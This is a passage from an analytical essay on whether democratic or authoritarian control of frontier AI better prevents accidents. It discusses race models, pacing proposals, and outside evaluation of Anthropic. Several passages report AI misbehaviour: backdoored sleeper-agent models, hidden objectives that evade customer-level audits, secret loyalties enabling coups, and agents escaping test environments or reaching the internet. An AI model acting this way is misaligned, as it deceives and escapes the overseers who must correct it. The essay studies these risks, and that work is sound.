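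Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, asks in *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025) whether openness, long an advantage of democracies, could become a liability when change is fast. About 20 years ago he drew a "J-curve" to show how a country's stability depends on its openness. Closed dictatorships are fairly stable, mature democracies are more stable, and the countries in between are the least stable. Bremmer now fears that AI could reverse the curve, making closed systems more stable and open ones less so, because it gives more power to whoever controls the data and the best models.

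Bremmer's claim is about which governments survive, and he dreads the outcome. It would support authoritarian control as protection against accidents only if stable governments were also safer. They may not be, since a government can be stable because nobody hears about its mistakes. As a remedy, he hopes decentralised, open-source models will prevail, but this conflicts with prior control because no government can halt a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

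### The autocrat's information problem

The main objection to the authoritarian case builds on Popper's point that a dictator hears no complaints. If subordinates hide bad news, the ruler has the power to halt but does not know when to use it.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) treats political systems as ways for governments to get feedback on whether their policies are working. Democratic feedback is often poor, since voters blame politicians for things beyond their control and opposition parties exaggerate, but people in a democracy can point out a mistake without going to prison. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials did not use it as intended. They punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important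 local political meetings were over. The central government could impose a lockdown at any time, but officials in Wuhan were trying to keep the news from it.

Some rulers hope to learn from AI what their officials will not tell them. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse, because the leader's beliefs influence which data the state collects and what the system searches for, so the results tend to confirm those beliefs. Officials also learn to make the numbers look good. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and the villagers then became poor again.

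Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe another difficulty, this one in the surveillance of citizens, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that looks for threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people and angers them, but if it is high, real opponents escape. If ten people in a million are real threats and the system is right 99 percent of the time, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

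This arithmetic matters less for frontier AI companies, because there are so few that a government could investigate every alarm by hand. But distorted reports would still be just as much of a problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflate them when their superiors demand vigilance. An official posted to an AI laboratory would be under the same pressure. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. If officials also used safety halts to punish companies that had fallen out of favour, engineers would have another reason to withhold information from inspectors.

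Chinese employees can still warn the authorities privately. *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* describes this as speaking "up" instead of "out", but also raises the concern that officials inside the companies would ignore a problem or fix it only superficially, because nobody wants a reputation as a troublemaker. Private warnings also leave out people the government has not thought to ask. In the discussion under *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, one commenter answers the suggestion that China may be the better steward of AI safety by asking whether a Chinese forum could hold the opposite debate. It could not do so freely. Even when Chinese scholars got the draft rules on generative AI changed in 2023, they were asking for looser rules.

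A blunt halt is a better answer to the information problem because it needs very little information. To enforce a ban on all training runs above a certain size, the government would need to know only who was using large numbers of chips, which is much harder to hide than a worrying test result. It would not have to rely on engineers admitting to faults. China did something similar with its zero-Covid policy, which compensated for poor local information by restricting almost everyone. Farrell and colleagues accept that the policy worked well at first.

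It was also very costly, and Anastasopoulos and Lian use it as their main example of "threshold whiplash". Local officials enforced the restrictions rigidly for nearly three years, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced that it was lifting most of them. A halt on all AI development could end the same way. The government would be under growing pressure to lift it, and might give in whether or not the technology was safe by then. Any government with economic ambitions would prefer to stop one dangerous project and let the safe ones continue, but the information problem is most serious for a government that tries to do this.

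### Able to stop, and willing to

People who defend authoritarian control often infer that because China's government can stop a project, it will want to. There is good evidence that it can. It suspended Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute, and it could surely suspend a training run.

An authoritarian state's willingness to use these powers is much less certain than its ability to. Shen argues that authoritarian control has an advantage only if leaders treat the problem as a priority and make sure that everyone below them knows it. By her account, the Chinese leadership took environmental protection seriously only after the Party congress of 2012. In the decade before, the state was just as authoritarian and reducing sulphur dioxide was already a key state policy, but local leaders sometimes sacrificed it to goals that mattered more for their promotion.

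Chinese officials are at least aware of the danger from AI. According to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an official safety framework lists among the risks that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction and that an AI system could copy itself beyond human control, which it calls "rogue replication". But the leadership wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. If Singer and Sheehan are right that the leadership loosens its control of technology companies when it thinks China is behind, it has a strong reason to be lenient now.

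Shih's idea about the Party's fear of losing power is the best reason to expect a halt, but it applies to only some accidents. A superintelligence out of control would threaten the Party directly. A medical model that harmed thousands of patients would threaten it mainly if the public found out, and censoring the news would be easier than stopping the company. The same fear could lead the Party to halt a rogue AI but hide a smaller accident, even if the smaller accident was a warning that a rogue AI was coming.

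## The objection that trying to win causes the accidents

An American company that expects a Chinese rival to overtake it has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and so does a Chinese company that fears an American one. Critics say that telling democracies they must win puts this pressure on every developer, whatever its government. If they are right, a country with free newspapers and independent courts could still cause a disaster because its engineers were rushing.

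The hurry could also weaken the institutions that catch mistakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. Politicians may also reject safety rules for fear of losing the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. Rice's argument depends on openness, so it weakens as her listeners try more urgently to win.

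There is some direct evidence that people in a race take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The result is only suggestive, because players in an experiment have far less to lose than a company does.

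Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu expected AI to match his specialist skills within a year, but thought other companies would build it even if he held his own company back, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He added that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu was worried about his career rather than accidents, but an engineer in either country could use the same reasoning to justify skipping a safety test.

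### Is there anything to win?

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, criticizes what Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies develops powerful AI quickly, keeps advanced chips from its adversaries, and gains military superiority. The coalition then offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that stop competing. Tegmark thinks this strategy would almost guarantee that China would race too and that both sides would cut corners on safety.

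He distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people), a suicide race because, in his view, developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. His argument depends on this claim, because if companies learn to control AGI before they build it, finishing first is an advantage and the race is an ordinary arms race. Supporters of the entente accept that AGI could escape control, but they expect to prevent that.

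Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and would allow no AGI until a developer could show that it was controllable. Deciding which AI counts as a tool is harder now than it was in 2024, because the leading companies sell agents that work alone for hours, and an agent is a tool only as long as it does what its user asked.

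*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the more a superintelligence is worth racing for, the more dangerous the race becomes. The argument does not rely on an estimate of how hard control is. It starts from the belief, held by supporters of a race, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. The system would also have to improve very fast, since rivals could keep up with slow improvement, and this would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control. A rival government might even attack the data centres before the project was finished.

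They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. The common view is that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

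Trust can still fail, as another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence if they built one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If a Chinese success seems as bad to them as losing control, they will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman therefore want each country to be able to check that the other is holding back. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. I doubt many inspectors would agree in late 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence also train commercial models in the same data centres.

 

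Their argument applies to a race for superintelligence, and they accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without entering one.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises Amodei's warnings about China. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he points out that Amodei fears AI systems that escape human control, yet treats the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. A lead in AI would not protect anyone if the systems could not be controlled. Bauschard also thinks that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing believe it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. They might also tell their own laboratories to hurry.

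### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the objection into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

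The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the follower can win by taking fewer precautions. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *L*, and the enmity *e*. To win, the follower has to reduce its own safety level to just below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth about *s* − *L* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower has no reason to cut its precautions as long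 as

*s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by racing. If the enmity rises to 1, the leader can keep its safety level no higher than 0.2.

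| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

A lead over a rival improves safety, but hostility between the two reduces that benefit. Doubling the lead does no good if it also doubles the hostility, which could happen if a country extended its lead by cutting off its rival's supply of chips.

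The formula does not include the type of government, so in the model a dictatorship and a democracy with the same lead and the same enmity would take the same precautions. But this is an assumption of the model, not evidence that governments make no difference. The model has a single disaster with no chance to notice a mistake and fix it, so it leaves out everything that Rice thinks democracies are good at. Government could also affect the result indirectly, through enmity. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would end political freedom has an enmity close to 1, so persuading American developers that democracies must win could make them less careful.

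Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two fully informed teams have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Adding a third team raises it to 75 percent. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers it to 42 percent. These figures are useful only for comparison, because nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into the model's units.

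The paper's most surprising result is that the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 50 percent if neither of the two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This would count against open societies, whose companies publish more about what their models can do.

### When the danger restrains both sides

In that model each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and that each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger unless a firm's AI gets ahead of it. Once either firm's AI is ahead, a disaster could happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

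Whether the firms race depends on how great the danger is. When it is low, they race, because each gains more from progress than it expects to lose in a disaster. When it is high, always racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival does not. In between, the firms might race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

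In one of their examples from this middle range, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and both firms would be better off if they slowed down together. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. The leader therefore keeps racing to avoid a loss of only about 1.5 percent.

So two competing firms that care only about profit may slow down, rather than race each other into disaster, if they are frightened enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The weakness is that the firms in their model know exactly how dangerous the technology is. A real company that underestimates the danger will behave as if it were in the low-risk case, and its executives have a financial incentive to underestimate it.

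Their result about information is also nearly the opposite of the earlier one. When firms can hide their newest models for a while before release, pacing becomes harder in the middle range, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds. This model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies compete for years and can change course after each release. If so, accidents are less likely when laboratories are open about what they have built but not yet released, and democracies could require that openness by law.

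### Spending the lead on caution

Defenders of an American lead can accept much of this. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader has more room for caution as its lead grows, so a country that wants to be careful should first get well ahead. Amodei made this argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He thought export controls on chips could create such a lead, and that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make its systems safe.

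He was still pessimistic about slowing down in January 2026. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he thought it was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on. In September he changed his mind, partly because of the attack by OpenAI's agents and partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. Amodei now proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

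1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic has already promised, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

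Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and wants outsiders to confirm that they have. Pacing in this sense does not mean halting all training. He writes that the extra time would be useful because today's models provide many examples of dangerous behaviour to study, while those of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

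Bauschard reports that Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. That lead is about six months, and he hopes for a year or two. If American companies used all of their lead, they would reach the most dangerous stage level with their rivals, and the 2013 model predicts no precautions at all in that situation. To get the full year or two, the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

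Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that computing power is a better measure of the American lead than months. On his figures, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the American laboratory's advantage could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. American companies could then give up some of their lead, using part of their computing power to keep pace with China and the rest for safety and security. This works only while China cannot get many more chips or concentrate its existing ones more effectively.

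Parrack also argues that caution may cause very little delay. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. A country that races ahead with poor security may be doing research that its rival will steal, and a lead that can be stolen quickly doesn't give it time to be careful.

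### From the essay to a six-week delay

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea in the September essay, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

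Antitrust law exists because companies that agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and a safety agreement can look much the same from outside. The law is one of democracy's defining checks on private power, but here it discourages AI companies from slowing down together. China's government could order its companies to slow down without this difficulty. Congress could remove the difficulty by exempting safety agreements, or by setting the pace itself so that the companies would not need to agree.

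Other critics object to slowing down at all. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that the race can be won by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and release tests depend on someone staying in charge of a model, and nobody stays in charge of an open-weight one. China is already ahead in the open-weight market, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy is probably right that strict release rules would hurt American open-weight models, but he gives no reason to think that winning quickly would be safe.

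On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. He still opposed a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

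The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have very little effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research carries on during the six weeks, so most of the progress happens anyway. He expects more from the waiting periods, if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

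| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the six-week delay would help China little, because it would shorten a six-month lead by only three days, or less than two percent. It would also do little as pacing, at least if the aim is to postpone dangerous capabilities, although it would give Anthropic's engineers six more weeks to secure and align this one model. The longer waiting period would test Amodei's position more seriously, since it could use up most of the lead if China did nothing similar.

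Lifland doubts that an American slowdown alone would be long enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland hopes that a pause would make an agreement possible, but Amodei fears that it would let China get ahead. Who is right depends largely on how Chinese leaders would respond, which neither can test in advance.

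Mowshowitz objects to a different part of Amodei's strategy, the "race to the top", in which a leading company sets an example of responsible behaviour and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and drawing others into both races. Amodei also says that good practices spread even from a company that is not in front, which makes the lead less necessary to his strategy than the rest of his argument suggests.

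### Helping a rival avoid accidents

If an accident in either country could harm both, each has a reason to make the other safer. The two models' results are closest on this point. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Sharing only safety methods could reduce enmity and speed up safety research without giving away much of the lead.

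The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting them with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so in December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech that he expected the Soviets to notice.

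In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that whether countries share weapons safety technology depends partly on how complicated it is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. More complex safety systems require practical know-how that scientists learn by working together, so they have to trust each other and may reveal secrets about the weapons. American and Russian weapons scientists managed to work together on security in the 1990s. Similar contacts with Chinese scientists ended later that decade amid accusations of espionage.

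Some AI safety knowledge is as easy to share as McNaughton's idea. One company can tell another that its agents escaped from a test environment, and how, without revealing the design of its model. Training methods are harder to share. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful. An American company that taught a Chinese rival to align its models might therefore also help it catch up.

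*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and planned a protocol on best practices. The protocol was meant to prevent misuse of the strongest models by criminals and other non-state groups. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead, and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". Before further talks planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to share their worries about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of its development.

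That month, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it and called for the United States to keep its export controls. A hotline could help with the second step of error correction by carrying a warning from one country to the other, whichever was ahead.

An agreement to have a hotline leaves the harder decisions open. The governments would need to define an incident, including whether a near miss counts. They would need deadlines for reporting and some way to learn of incidents inside private companies. They would also have to decide how much detail to share, since explaining how an agent broke into a computer system could help the other side do it on purpose. They could have settled some of this at the dialogue due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

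Even with a good channel between Washington and Beijing, Beijing cannot warn Washington about an accident that local officials have hidden from it. American companies also have reasons to keep quiet about accidents. Other countries matter too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could reach the frontier today, but if the necessary computing power keeps getting cheaper, an agreement between Washington and Beijing will cover a shrinking share of the developers who could cause a serious accident.

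## The objection that the winner would escape democratic checks

The objection is that winning the race could make the winner powerful enough to ignore the reporters, courts, customers and rival companies that can now put pressure on a careless laboratory. The United States could then win without a serious accident and still be unable to correct the next mistake. Even in a democracy, nobody elects the managers of a laboratory. They decide what to train, how long to test it and when their own staff may start using it, and the public often hears of a model only when it goes on sale.

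People who raise this objection are mostly worried about a coup, which would be deliberate and so not an accident. But a winner with no political ambitions may also misjudge whether its AI is safe, and if nobody can overrule it, the mistake will go uncorrected.

### How the checks on a coup also prevent accidents

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. If a leader orders something outrageous, too few of them may comply. This limit would disappear if AI systems loyal to one person could do the work instead.

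A laboratory's staff are also a safeguard against accidents. The engineer who runs a test is usually the first to see an odd result, and can tell colleagues, refuse to approve the model or go to a reporter. *Liberty by Design* calls refusal and whistleblowing "implicit guardrails" and expects them to vanish from any institution that automates its work. AI companies have already begun to automate theirs, and AI writes most of the code at the major ones, according to Amodei. With fewer people involved, fewer can notice a fault or report it. If a company checks a model with a system built from that same model, the system may share the fault.

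On the other hand, AI can look through far more material than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its model Claude had reached the open internet during tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a human team years. But in an earlier, smaller search, Anthropic's AI agents had missed a set of transcripts that included a break-in at another organisation. The company found that set while gathering material to show METR, the independent evaluator.

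*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of secret loyalties. Someone with enough control over training, such as a chief executive or a hacker, might produce a model that behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. The model might then pass the loyalty on to later models it helps train. Using it to seize power would be misuse rather than an accident, but a laboratory that can't find a planted loyalty probably can't find a dangerous goal that arose by chance either.

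The experimental evidence on finding such things is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data identified the goal. The fourth team failed, and it could only exchange messages with the model, much as a customer would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but people with only a customer's access could hardly check this.

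The last mechanism is sole access. A few people might be the only ones able to use the strongest models, which could plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist them. For accidents, the trouble is that a company can use a model internally for some time before release, so the first serious mistake may come from a system that no regulator or academic has seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. Adding recent internal models makes that hard to maintain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

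A coup of this kind needs AI that can replace much of an army or a civil service, and nobody has that yet. An accident can happen just because the few people who know about a model are too busy, too loyal or too confident to look for its faults.

### How much outsiders can see

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give an unusually good idea of what the public misses. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample and question wording made the results weak evidence about overall risk.

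The next review, in October, covered the risk that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that this risk was low for the July models, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured.

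METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

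Readers cannot fully judge these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a legitimate safety reason, since a document showing how one laboratory doubled its pace may help others in California or China do the same. But the same information is also very valuable commercially, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made a particular deletion for safety or commercial reasons.

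Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

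The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. Companies can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in these filings, so securities law acts as a check on a private laboratory, even though most people would not think of it as a safety rule.

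Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to verify, Cotra points out, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that outside scientists, who have much less to gain than employees from going faster, should be able to read the evidence and disagree with the evaluator. Public documents are also the main way competitors learn about each other's safety work, because social and legal barriers make it hard to exchange details privately. Redactions meant to keep rivals from going faster can therefore also hinder their safety work.

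### A secret national project

A government could also decide to build the strongest AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. This would count as democratic control because voters could still remove the government in charge, but they would know very little about what the project was doing.

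Most members of Congress who voted money for the original Manhattan Project did not know what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter, and Truman learned the full story only after he became president.

Secrecy also made the project more dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and saw that workers were storing uranium solution in quantities that might start a chain reaction. The army had told the workers as little as possible about the work, so they did not know the danger, and the mistake went unnoticed until Segrè's visit. Richard Feynman, whom the Los Alamos laboratory sent to help, later recalled that he had to insist on explaining the physics to the plant's staff before they could make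 it safe.

Supporters of a national project have a serious case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a private chief executive should not command a superintelligence, and that the American state has a chain of command and constitutional checks that have lasted more than two centuries. A government could protect models from theft better than a start-up can. A single project would have no domestic rival to race, so it could use more of its lead to work on safety. Congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general, for example, provide some oversight of secret programmes. The president could also order a halt without a new law, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the present American system.

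Much of this depends on leaders wanting to hear about problems. Committees learn mostly what the agency tells them, and an employee who takes a classified safety concern to a newspaper risks prison. Reviews like METR's would probably remain classified, and a government project would make no filings to investors. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and that they build protections against a coup into any plan for one. For accidents, the equivalent protection would be a group of outsiders with security clearance and a right to report to Congress, so that finding a hazard would not depend on luck, as it did with Segrè.

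### If the leading democracy weakens

The case for an American lead assumes that the United States will keep exposing and correcting mistakes. *Democracy Report 2026*, from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates the world's political systems, moved the United States from its top category, liberal democracy, to electoral democracy. This is the first time in more than 50 years that the country has not been rated a liberal democracy.

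V-Dem defines an electoral democracy as one with free elections and reasonable freedom of speech. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that effectively restrain the government, and these are among the institutions that would force a reluctant official to act on a dangerous model. The ratings depend heavily on experts' judgements, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that such experts may have become more pessimistic without democracy getting much worse. Still, a downgrade on these restraints should worry anyone who relies on Rice's argument.

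AI might speed up democratic decline. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that rulers shared power partly because they needed mass armies and educated workers, and that automation would reduce both needs. It cites a study which found that only about one in five democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid breaking down. Many democracies are young, however, so this figure may be a poor guide to an old one like the United States.

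A weaker American democracy would narrow the safety gap between American and Chinese control, though it would not make Chinese control any safer. An administration with little to fear from judges could help a favoured company conceal an accident, or halt the work of a company that had criticised it. American engineers would then have the same reasons to keep quiet as Chinese engineers. Another democracy could not easily take America's place, because every frontier model is American.

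### Limits on governments and companies

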